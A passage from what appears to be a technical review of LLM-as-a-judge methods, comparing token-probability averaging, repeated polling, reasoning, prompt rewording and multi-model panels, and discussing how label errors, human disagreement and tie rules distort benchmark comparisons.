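A judge's token probabilities allow the same averaging without polling. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and three small judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The data came from MT-Bench and RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The judges scored each response separately from 1 to 9, scored both in one prompt, or picked the winner. Wang and colleagues decided each pair by either the most probable verdict or the mean of the judgement distribution. A correct choice earned one point and a tie earned half a point.

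The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, task, data category and prompt. The table shows overall accuracy on RewardBench for two of the judges.

| Judge | Task | Most probable, CoT | Most probable, direct | Mean, CoT | Mean, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Score each response | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | Pick the winner | 88.4% | 89.7% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
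| Llama 3.1 8B | Score each response | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pick the winner | 68.9% | 58.9% | 74.2% | 68.6% |

Most of the mean's advantage in scoring comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable direct scores were equal on 17 per cent of RewardBench pairs. On those pairs, the mean favoured the better response 72 per cent of the time, whereas a tie counts as 50 per cent. That adds about 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 points, which is nearly all of the difference between 84.0 and 88.0. On pairs without a tie, the two methods were about equally accurate.

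The probabilities also help when position bias makes a judge change its verdict with the order of the responses. Counting such a conflict as a tie wastes information if the probabilities strongly favoured one response in one order and were almost even in the other. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned and could declare ties, adding its probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7 to 73.1 per cent.

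*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used probabilities to make a judge's scores and comparisons more consistent. With ordinary whole-number scores, Llama 3.1 70B's scores and comparisons conflicted on 23.3 per cent of pairs, for example when the response with the higher score lost the direct comparison. Using a finer scale and taking the mean of the probability distribution over scores cut this to 14.9 per cent. The finer scale may account for part of the improvement, and the figure measures only the judge's consistency, not its accuracy.

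### When direct verdicts beat reasoning

Wang and colleagues found that direct verdicts beat chain-of-thought in 30 of the 40 scoring cases that used the mean. The small judges account for most of that result. When these judges scored responses separately, dropping the reasoning raised their accuracy on RewardBench by 6.6 to 10.6 points. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only 0.6 points on RewardBench and fell 0.4 points on MT-Bench.

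Reasoning usually helped when the judge picked a winner, although GPT-4o did better without it on RewardBench. Prometheus-2 showed the largest effect, with its accuracy on MT-Bench falling from 75.4 to 33.4 per cent without reasoning. Random choice would score 50 per cent, so the judge was failing at the task, probably because its developers had trained it to write feedback first. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses is harder for a judge than scoring one, so a small judge gains more from reasoning than it loses by giving up the information in its distribution.

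*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* supports the exception for small judges that pick a winner. It tested three Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking off, with thinking on, and with thinking off but several verdicts combined, which took three times the computation. The averages below weight the benchmark's four categories equally.

| Judge | Direct, one call | Direct, polled | Thinking, one call |
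|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.9% | 53.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.6% | 68.1% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 79.1% | 80.0% | 89.7% |

For the 4B model, thinking improved accuracy about ten times as much as polling did, and used less than twice the computation of a single direct verdict. In the mathematics and code category, polling raised the model's accuracy from 77.1 to 77.8 per cent, while thinking raised it to 96.1. Polling can't make up for a calculation that the judge never does. The study didn't test thinking and polling together, so it doesn't show whether polling would have raised accuracy above 96.1 per cent.

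Qwen3's developers trained it to reason at length, so its large gains don't show how the brief explanation that Wang and colleagues requested would affect an ordinary model.

### How one chain narrows the distribution

According to Wang and colleagues, reasoning harms scoring because it narrows the judgement distribution. With scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution for a single RewardBench response was 0.103 for direct verdicts and 0.039 after reasoning, or about 0.8 and 0.3 points on the original nine-point scale. Once the judge has written that an answer is "accurate but thin", for example, that text implies a particular score and makes the others improbable.

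However, the spread after one chain leaves out the differences between chains. Wang and colleagues used a single greedy chain for each judgement, and they list aggregating many chains among the things they did not try. Their result therefore compares a direct judge's full distribution with a small part of a reasoning judge's distribution, and does not test reasoning combined with polling.

Suppose a judge is torn 60 to 40 between a 4 and a 5, so that the mean of its direct distribution is 4.4. If it reasons first, 60 per cent of its chains argue for a 4 and 40 per cent for a 5, and each chain leaves the judge 97 per cent sure of the score it argued for. Reading the probabilities after one chain gives a mean of either 4.03 or 4.97, depending on the chain. If five chains split three to two in favour of 4, the mean of their results is

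$$\frac{3 \times 4.03 + 2 \times 4.97}{5} = 4.41$$

Polling has only partly recovered the information missing from each chain, because five chains will split in exactly this way only about a third of the time. The standard error of their mean is about 0.2 points, compared with nearly 0.5 for a single chain.

The BIGGEN-Bench results fit this account. With the full prompt, the mean of five scores correlated equally well with human scores with and without reasoning, so polling seems to have recovered any information that single chains had lost. The example assumes that reasoning leaves the judge's overall lean unchanged, but on a mathematics problem the main purpose of reasoning is to change that lean, and the direct judge's 4.4 might be wrong.

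A wide distribution is also only a weak warning sign. When GPT-4o scored MT-Bench responses, the rank correlation between the spread of its distributions and disagreement among human graders was 0.24 for direct verdicts and 0.21 after reasoning. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) found that variation between a judge's repeated scores identified its mistakes with an AUROC of about 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

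### One reading or five chains

Reading the rating distribution takes one short call. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), for example, gets it from the model's scores for the rating tokens at the end of the prompt, so the judge doesn't have to generate any text.

A one-token verdict can cost far less than five verdicts with reasoning. Lail and Markham list GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 1,000-token prompt with a one-token verdict costs about a quarter of a cent. Five separate calls with the same prompt, each producing a 150-token rationale, cost about 2.4 cents, more than nine times as much. If the provider charges for the prompt only once when it returns several replies, the five replies cost about 1.4 cents, still more than five times as much.

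For a judge with a good rubric, reading the token probabilities once may provide everything that repeated polling would. Yamauchi and colleagues recommend averaging direct scores because this is cheap and agrees with human judgments as well as reasoning does. With unlimited polls, their average would approach the mean score weighted by the token probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* uses these probabilities, not sampled verdicts, as the baseline that its internal signals must outperform. *JudgeMoE* (2026), a method for combining several judges, draws much of its useful signal from the full distributions of scores.

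Some providers do not return token probabilities, and *Auditing the Judge* describes a commercial service that returns them for only the 20 most likely tokens. Twenty are usually enough for a yes-or-no verdict or a nine-point scale, but they cannot cover every score from 1 to 100.

Models that always think before answering are harder to handle because they have no direct verdict to read. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, limited its direct judges to 10 tokens. Models that always think used all 10 on reasoning and never reached a verdict. Polling several chains remains the practical way to estimate such a judge's distribution of verdicts.

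### Polling and effort in newer judges

Two 2026 studies test newer judges, but each varies only one of the two steps. Lail and Markham polled OpenAI and Anthropic models up to eight times on RewardBench 2, where each question has one correct response and three worse ones. The judge scored each response from 1 to 10 in a separate call. The prompt asked for a short explanation before the score, so every version of the judge reasoned a little, even with the models' hidden reasoning turned off.

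Eight polls raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7 to 81.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72.3 to 82.7. About 70 per cent of the gain came with the first three polls. These gains are much larger than the zero to four points that majority votes usually add, partly because Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error. GPT-5.4 had ties on 20.4 per cent of the questions after one poll and on 4.5 per cent after eight, so much of the improvement came from breaking ties.

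If every tie was between the correct response and one other, counting each tie as half a point would raise the two accuracies to 81.9 and 83.8 per cent, leaving a gain of 1.9 points. This is a rough correction, and the true gain would be larger if many ties involved three responses or left out the correct one. Having fewer ties still helps someone who needs a single winner, but breaking ties at random would provide part of the same benefit.

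Polling a cheap judge repeatedly was often better value than using an expensive one. Eight polls of Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 84.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.7 per cent for the larger Sonnet 4.6, at about a quarter of the cost. Adding a one-sentence criterion for each type of question raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.0 points with one poll and by 2.1 points with eight, so clearer instructions improved accuracy beyond what polling achieved alone.

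Lail and Markham did not test direct verdicts or longer reasoning. They point out that more reasoning may reduce the variation between scores and so replace some of the polling, as it seems to have done for GPT-4o without a rubric.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied reasoning effort without polling, and only on the task where the judge had the answer key. In a second task, their ten reasoning models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences in a single call. The average error, converted to a seven-point scale, was 0.55 when the models rated on that scale and 0.44 when they rated from 0 to 1 in decimals or from 0 to 100. The human ratings were averages over at least ten people, so they often fell between whole numbers. A finer scale let the judge give such in-between ratings without repeated calls.

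A finer scale may work less well without reasoning. When Wang and colleagues replaced their nine-point scale with a 99-point one, the accuracy of GPT-4o's most probable score on RewardBench rose from 85.1 to 86.1 per cent with reasoning but fell from 84.0 to 81.7 per cent without it. Even after reasoning, GPT-4o gave a typical multiple of five about 18 times the probability of the numbers next to it, so many of the extra steps on the scale went almost unused.

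## Varying the prompt or the model between polls

Polling one model repeatedly with the same prompt does not remove the judge's consistent biases. Varying the wording, the order of the responses or the model between polls can cancel the part of the bias that depends on those choices. However, models from different companies share many of the same errors, and in one test nine of them together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Panels of models are usually more accurate than their average member but often no more accurate than their best one.

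### Which leans cancel

Suppose two responses are equally good, and a judge picks the first one 70 per cent of the time. If response A comes first in all five polls, A wins the majority vote 84 per cent of the time. If half the polls put B first, each response gets about half the votes. Swapping the order doesn't correct a preference for long responses, because it doesn't change their length. To cancel that preference, some of the polls would have to favour shorter responses.

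The gain from k votes depends on how closely their errors match. Let σ² be the variance of one vote's error across items, and ρ the correlation between the errors of two votes. The variance of the mean error is then

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean of } k) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Here ρ includes the judge's bias on individual items, because the polls share any mistake that the judge repeats every time. Suppose σ² is 1. If five identical polls have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their mean is 0.84, and more polls cannot bring it below 0.8. If five varied polls have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 0.36, with a floor of 0.2. The formula leaves out any error that is the same on every item, such as scoring everything a point too high. Averaging does not remove that error either if all the polls share it.

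### Rewording the prompt

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its prompt. They had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each of a set of standard judging prompts. For example, one paraphrase of "Is the response understandable?" asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". Five models judged items from 12 datasets with all five wordings, at a temperature close to zero.

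When the wording stayed the same, five runs agreed with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) of 0.89. When it changed, kappa averaged 0.40 across the models and tasks in the main breakdown, and the paper's headline figure is 0.24. Human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. When the judge checked answers to reading questions, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third among four systems, depending on the wording.

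No wording was consistently the best, so a developer can't solve the problem by finding the right prompt. Subasic and colleagues instead combined the five verdicts in several ways and measured how well each combination correlated with human ratings on three datasets. The table also includes their figures for the default prompt alone.

| Dataset | Default prompt | Average | Majority | Over 50% consensus only | Consensus, otherwise average |
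|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues recommend the consensus rule, which has the highest correlation on every dataset. But the rule gives no verdict when fewer than three of the five wordings agree, which they compare to discarding such items in human studies. Across all their rating tasks, the wordings reached a consensus on only 59 per cent of items. The rule's correlations therefore appear to come from an easier subset, the items on which wording mattered least.

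The last column keeps every item, so it is the fair comparison with averaging. It is higher than averaging on Upheld and lower on the other two datasets. The Upheld result is doubtful, because the reported confidence interval for 0.61 is identical to the one for averaging's 0.54 (0.48 to 0.62). Plain averaging is the safer choice because it beat the default prompt on all three datasets, while the majority verdict did worse than the default on two of them.

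Polling five times with the same prompt might have produced much of the same gain, but Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. At a temperature of 0.7, repeated runs of one prompt agreed with a kappa of 0.39, so sampling made verdicts vary about as much as rewording did. Averaging these runs would also reduce the sampling noise, but not the bias caused by the prompt's wording.

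To save calls, they also trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the consensus. They estimate that it cuts the average from five calls per item to two. They count 69 per cent of all items as needing one call, but 69 per cent is the classifier's success rate on stable items only. On rating tasks, where the default prompt matched the consensus 44 per cent of the time, the classifier's error rates imply an average of about three calls.

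### Panels of different models

The best-known early panel is from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). Three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) checked answers against a reference, and the paper compared their majority verdict with a single GPT-4 call. The panel cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4. The table shows each judge's kappa with human graders.

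| Dataset | GPT-4 | Average panel member | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on the first two datasets mostly because its members were already better at this task. Its kappa was 0.02 to 0.03 higher than its average member's and barely higher than its best member's. GPT-4 may have done badly because it brought in outside knowledge instead of just comparing two answers. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725.

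Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many errors such judges share. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a verdict counted as an error if it differed from their most common label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula Mouzouni uses for correlated calls, the nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6.

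The majority verdict was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 67.5 per cent for the average judge and 71.8 per cent for the best. On two similar datasets and on RewardBench, the panel did 2.5 to 6.5 points worse than its best member. This can happen when the other members are much less accurate. For example, if five judges have an average error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the panel's variance is 0.68, which is worse than the best judge's if that judge has a variance of 0.5. However, finding the best judge requires human labels, and someone without them may reasonably prefer a panel to a judge picked at random.

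Ambiguous items, on which people also disagreed, may explain some of the shared errors. But the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80 per cent of people chose the same label.

Choosing models from different companies helped very little. The average error correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for the rest, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Kohli also reran the whole panel with a reworded prompt, with the labels in reverse order and at a higher temperature, and the average correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. Each rerun applied the same change to all nine judges, so these results don't show the effect of mixing several wordings. Chain-of-thought raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy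 to 69.2 per cent. Reasoning before the verdict can therefore make a panel less useful, at least on a task with little to calculate.

Larger panels have the same limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same kinds of task and again found about two effective votes when they scored verdicts as right or wrong. They also compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. By that measure, the 32 judges were about as accurate as two to four randomly chosen people.

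Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two strong but redundant members with weaker ones that made different mistakes, which raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so some of that small gain may be luck.

Studies with newer judges also found little benefit from combining their verdicts. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, the majority verdict of eight judges matched human labels about as well as the best single judge (47.9 against 48.1 in one comparison, 50.4 against 50.3 in another). In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median score of three judges was less accurate than the score of the most accurate judge on every dataset, by up to 14.7 points, although the difference was statistically clear on only two.

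Judges from the same developer don't necessarily share biases either. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), LLM judges tried to find the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong. Two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other far more often than with the older OpenAI models GPT-5.5 and o3. One group tended to blame early steps and the other late ones, so a combined verdict depends on how many judges come from each group.

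### What the third judge adds

The Office Comprehension Benchmark shows how a panel can depend almost entirely on one member. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check whether answers about office documents contained particular claims. The majority verdict counted. They then removed each judge in turn and recorded how often the other two disagreed:

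| Judge removed | Remaining two disagree | Kappa between remaining two |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0% | 0.724 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 0.773 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 0.579 |

Shaik and colleagues conclude that all three judges are worth keeping, because the third often has to break a tie. But their figures also reveal how often each judge was outvoted. With three yes-or-no votes, any disagreement leaves exactly one judge in the minority. If c, g and m are the shares of claims on which Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were outvoted, then

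$$g + m = 14.0, \quad c + g = 11.1, \quad c + m = 22.0$$

The calculated rate of disagreement with the panel's verdict is about 9.6 per cent for Claude, 12.5 per cent for Gemini and 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.4. Using GPT-5.4 alone would have given the panel's verdict on about 98.4 per cent of claims, with a third of the calls.

This happened because the judges differed mainly in strictness. Claude passed 63.5 per cent of claims, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6 and Gemini passed 41.7. A majority vote of three judges tends to match the middle one. The leave-one-out test measures agreement with the panel, so it doesn't show whether the middle judge was closest to human graders.

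### Training judges on one another's answers

Group-based polling uses several models to train the judges. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes Genii, a method meant to reduce judges' tendency to favour their own answers. Several models answer the same question, and software measures how similar each answer is to the other models' answers. Every model then learns to prefer the most similar answer to the least similar one. After training, each model judges alone.

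The table compares Genii with majority voting over repeated polls of the original model. It averages accuracy over five benchmarks and self-preference over three sets of questions. Self-preference here is how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over another model's correct one.

| Judge | Accuracy, one call | Accuracy, repeated polls | Accuracy, Genii | Self-preference, one call | Self-preference, repeated polls | Self-preference, Genii |
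|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 51.0% | 49.5% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.5% | 61.9% | 64.2% | 39.8% | 43.8% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 69.1% | 50.6% |

Repeated polling made self-preference worse for Gemma and Qwen, as expected when a judge already leans towards its own answer on many items. Genii reduced self-preference in all three judges and made two of them more accurate, but Llama did slightly worse than with no training. Because Genii rewards similarity rather than correctness, the models could also learn one another's mistakes. A panel of judges trained this way might then be equivalent to fewer independent votes, but Liu, Xu and colleagues did not measure this.

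### Comparisons with the same number of calls

Very few studies compare k polls of one model with one poll of each of k models. Most compare a panel of models with a single call, so the panel benefits from extra votes as well as from variety.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) held the number of judging calls equal across the methods it compared. Five models answered the MT-Bench questions several times and also served as the judges. Each method allocated its five judging calls per question differently, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with the full panel's ranking.

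| Use of the five calls | Rank correlation with full panel | Different model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 0.716 | 51% |
| A random judge scores each of five answers | 0.955 | 33% |
| All five judges score one answer | 0.969 | 27% |
| Five judges take turns over five answers | 0.980 | 20% |

Having judges take turns requires no more judgments than using one judge, and it covers more answers than having every judge score the same one. It also limits the effect of favouritism. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B rated itself joint first, although the panel ranked it last. But Zhu and colleagues used the panel's average as the correct result, which puts any single judge at a disadvantage. Their test doesn't show that taking turns brings rankings closer to human ones, and any bias that all five judges share would remain.

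*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports a rare test that keeps the number of calls equal and scores the judges against an outside standard. Dooskin works at Squoosh, which sells AI predictions of how web pages will perform. The judges saw screenshots of two versions of a page and predicted which had won a real test with customers. Sixteen votes from Gemini 3 Flash, counted only when they were unanimous, had a kappa of 0.31 with the real results. Eight votes from Flash and eight from Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.34, a difference well within the margin of error. Mixing two prompts made no clear difference either.

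Both models came from Google and agreed with each other far more than with the real results, so they offered little variety. The task may also be nearly impossible from screenshots, since 15 human experts did no better than chance on a sample of the tests. A fair test for ordinary judging would use items with human labels, give one model and a varied panel the same number of calls, and include the panel's best member polled repeatedly.

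## Why comparisons on shared benchmarks mislead

Polling usually adds at most a few percentage points to a judge's accuracy, and reasoning often adds no more than that outside mathematics and code. Wrong labels, the choice of statistic or chance can each produce or hide a difference of that size. In many comparisons, the methods also differ in much more than reasoning or polling.

### Wrong labels

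Benchmarks score a judge against labels, and some labels are wrong. Suppose a yes-or-no judge gives the right verdict with probability a, and a label is wrong with probability e, whether or not the judge is right. The judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

If a random share e of a benchmark's binary labels is wrong, the measured accuracy gap between two judges is, on average, 1 − 2e times the true gap. With 10 per cent of labels wrong, a true gap of 5 points becomes 4, and a perfect judge scores 90 per cent. These errors make a difference harder to detect, but on average they don't change which judge comes out ahead.

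Label errors in real datasets can change how models rank. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking datasets, in which a model has to decide whether a document supports a statement. They found that 6.7 per cent of the labels were wrong and another 9.1 per cent of the items were ambiguous. When they corrected the wrong labels and dropped the ambiguous items, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth place among nine models.

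The cleaning may explain part of that fall. To save time, people checked only 344 items, all of which had a label that at least one of four large language models (LLMs) disagreed with. Nobody checked the wrong labels that all four models agreed with. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but the other LLMs in it probably make similar mistakes, and MiniCheck may make different ones.

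To compare two methods fairly, annotators can recheck the label of every item on which the methods disagree, without knowing which method gave which verdict. They don't need to recheck the other items, because when both methods give the same verdict, the label doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy.

### Labels written by a model

A model's labelling errors are more dangerous because a judge may make the same ones. Suppose a model labels a benchmark and gets 10 per cent of the labels wrong. Judge A is right on 85 per cent of items. It and the labels are both right on 83 per cent of items and both wrong on 8 per cent, so its measured accuracy is 91 per cent. Judge B is right on 90 per cent of items, but its errors are unrelated to the label errors, so it matches only 82 per cent of the labels and scores 9 points below Judge A despite being more accurate. GPT-4's labels in RealHall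 and the consensus labels in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test carry this risk.

The same problem arises when a judge scores other models without an answer key. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested nine judges on 39 models and found that every judge tended to score models more similar to itself higher.

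A sample of human labels makes it possible to correct such scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the sample to estimate q₁, the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and q₀, the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. If θ is a system's true accuracy, the share of answers the judge accepts is on average

$$\hat{p} = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

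and solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a system that is right 50 per cent of the time appears to be 60 per cent accurate, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time appears to be 78 per cent accurate. The apparent gap is 18 points instead of 30, and the formula recovers the true gap.

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems' answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore calls comparing two models more fragile than scoring one. Suppose two systems are both 70 per cent accurate. The judge wrongly accepts 10 per cent of all answers from the first system and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of all answers from the second, and makes no other mistakes. It is 90 per cent accurate on each system, yet it reports scores of 80 and 60 per cent. *Validating the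 Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that the bias depends on the difference in signed error (wrong acceptances minus wrong rejections) between the two systems, which the judge's overall accuracy does not reveal.

Most papers that use LLM judges do not report checking the judge against human verdicts. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, 254, or 37 per cent, compared its verdicts with human ones. Those 254 are fewer than 8 per cent of all 3,334 papers, most of which used no judge, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff mistakenly cite that figure as the share of studies that use an LLM judge.

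Another 179 papers included both an LLM judge and human ratings but did not compare them. About three-quarters of these measured at least one quality with both, so they could probably have made the comparison. The share of papers that compare automatic and human judgements may be lower in specialised areas. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed papers on measuring how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Of the 61 papers that marked answers right or wrong automatically, 14 (23 per cent) checked the marks against human ones.

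To test the effect of bad marks, Ilia and Aziz ranked seven measures of a model's confidence by AUROC, using human marks and then automatic ones. The measure that ranked first with human marks often dropped to between fourth and sixth with the worst automatic marks. The best measures were affected most, since bad marks hide the differences that those measures detect.

### The limit set by human disagreement

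Correct labels may not exist when the task is a matter of opinion. Researchers then compare a judge with the average of several people's ratings, and the noise in that average limits how high any judge can score.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, for example, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 predict how the European Court of Human Rights would rule in freedom of expression cases and write out its legal reasoning. Three senior law students and three LLM judges then rated how thoroughly the model had covered each of four legal steps, using the Court's own reasoning as the standard. They scored each step from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing.

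The judges agreed with one another much more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09). But their scores had only weak rank correlations with the students' average: 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

Those correlations look different once the students' own disagreement is taken into account. The Spearman–Brown formula works for several raters as well as for several polls. If 0.09 approximates the correlation between two students, the reliability of the average of three is

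$$r_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23$$

and the highest correlation that any judge could be expected to reach with that average is √0.23, or about 0.48. Even a judge that captured exactly what the students' ratings have in common would score 0.48, because the rest of the average is individual noise. GPT-5.5 therefore reached about 69 per cent of the maximum, DeepSeek 50 per cent and Claude 33 per cent. GPT-5.5's result is respectable by this standard, while Claude's is still poor.

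The limit of 0.48 is a rough estimate. Alpha also falls when some students are stricter than others, which does not limit a correlation in the same way, so the true limit may be higher. The alpha of 0.09 is also imprecise because the students rated texts about only 22 different cases. The limit would be 0.37 if alpha were 0.05, and 0.59 if it were 0.15.

The students disagreed less than their alpha of 0.09 suggests, since their ratings were within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, so much of that agreement would occur by chance, and alpha excludes chance agreement. For the texts that GPT-5.4 wrote without legal guidance, the judges' ratings were more spread out than the students' (standard deviations of 1.44 and 1.08), which may have raised the judges' alpha. When the same raters scored how concise the texts were, the judges agreed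 no better than the students, with alphas of 0.08 and 0.11.

Still, in other tests too, LLM judges agree with each other more than with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found this pattern across models from several companies and suggests possible reasons, including overly literal reading, similar training and a tendency to avoid top marks. Human raters may also follow conventions that aren't in the rubric.

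Noisy human ratings also make differences between methods look smaller. If reasoning raised a judge's correlation with the students' shared view from 0.60 to 0.70, its correlation with the average of these three students' ratings would rise only from 0.29 to 0.33. Using more raters reduces this effect. With ten students who agreed no better than these three, the limit would be about 0.71, and the same improvement would raise the measured correlation from 0.42 to 0.49.

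### What raw agreement and correlation leave out

Raw agreement depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose a judge and a human each pass 90 per cent of items and agree on 85 per cent. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

If each had passed half the items, the same 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

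In the human rights study, GPT-5.4 predicted the Court's ruling correctly in 77 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. The Court had found a violation in 77 per cent of them, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been as accurate as GPT-5.4 was with two of the three prompts.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. The law students gave the same answer 97 per cent of the time when asked whether a legal step was present, but their kappa was only 0.14 because nearly every step was present. With so few missing steps, the study could hardly test whether anyone could spot one. A benchmark needs enough items of each kind, and a paper should report how many of each the judge got right and wrong so that readers can work out raw agreement, kappa and the direction of the errors.

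Correlation does not detect whether a judge is consistently too strict or too lenient. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 LLM judges with three experts on 1,994 answers. Of these judges, 36 passed the first test by reaching a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. Only 27 of those also agreed with individual experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, as measured by kappa.

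The appropriate statistic depends on what the judge is used for. A judge with consistent biases can still rank models well, as Thakur and colleagues found with Mistral 7B. Its Scott's pi on individual answers was only 0.66, but its ranking of nine models correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking. The same judge would be a poor choice for deciding whether a particular answer is correct.

### Ties, missing items and mixed systems

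The rule for ties can decide which method scores higher. Suppose method A always picks a winner and is right on 80 of 100 pairs, while method B is right on 70, wrong on 10 and declares 20 ties. A leads 80% to 70% if ties count as errors, but B leads 87.5% to 80% if its ties are excluded from its score.

| Treatment of ties | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 80% | 70% |
| Count as half a point | 80% | 80% |
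| Leave out | 80% | 87.5% |

Counting ties as errors makes polling look much better, as it did in Lail and Markham's test. Excluding ties can make polling look worse, because the averaged judge is then scored on close pairs that a single call would rate as ties.

Leaving out items on which people disagree causes a similar problem. When Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on MT-Bench, they kept only the 1,132 of 1,814 items on which all the human votes agreed. Each remaining item has a clear right answer, but this filter removes 38 per cent of the benchmark, probably including many of the closest comparisons. MT-Bench has about 3,000 expert votes, or fewer than two per item, so some of the "unanimous" items probably had only one vote.

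Excluding items on which human voters disagreed can change which method wins. Suppose, as an invented example, that method A matches the majority of human votes on 90 per cent of the unanimous items and 55 per cent of the others, while method B matches it on 86 and 65 per cent. A wins by 4 points on the unanimous items, but B wins on the full set by 78.1 to 76.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also reporting a squared error on all 1,814 items, with the share of votes for each response as the target. By that measure too, the mean of GPT-4o's score distribution did better than its most probable score, with an error of 0.097 against 0.145.

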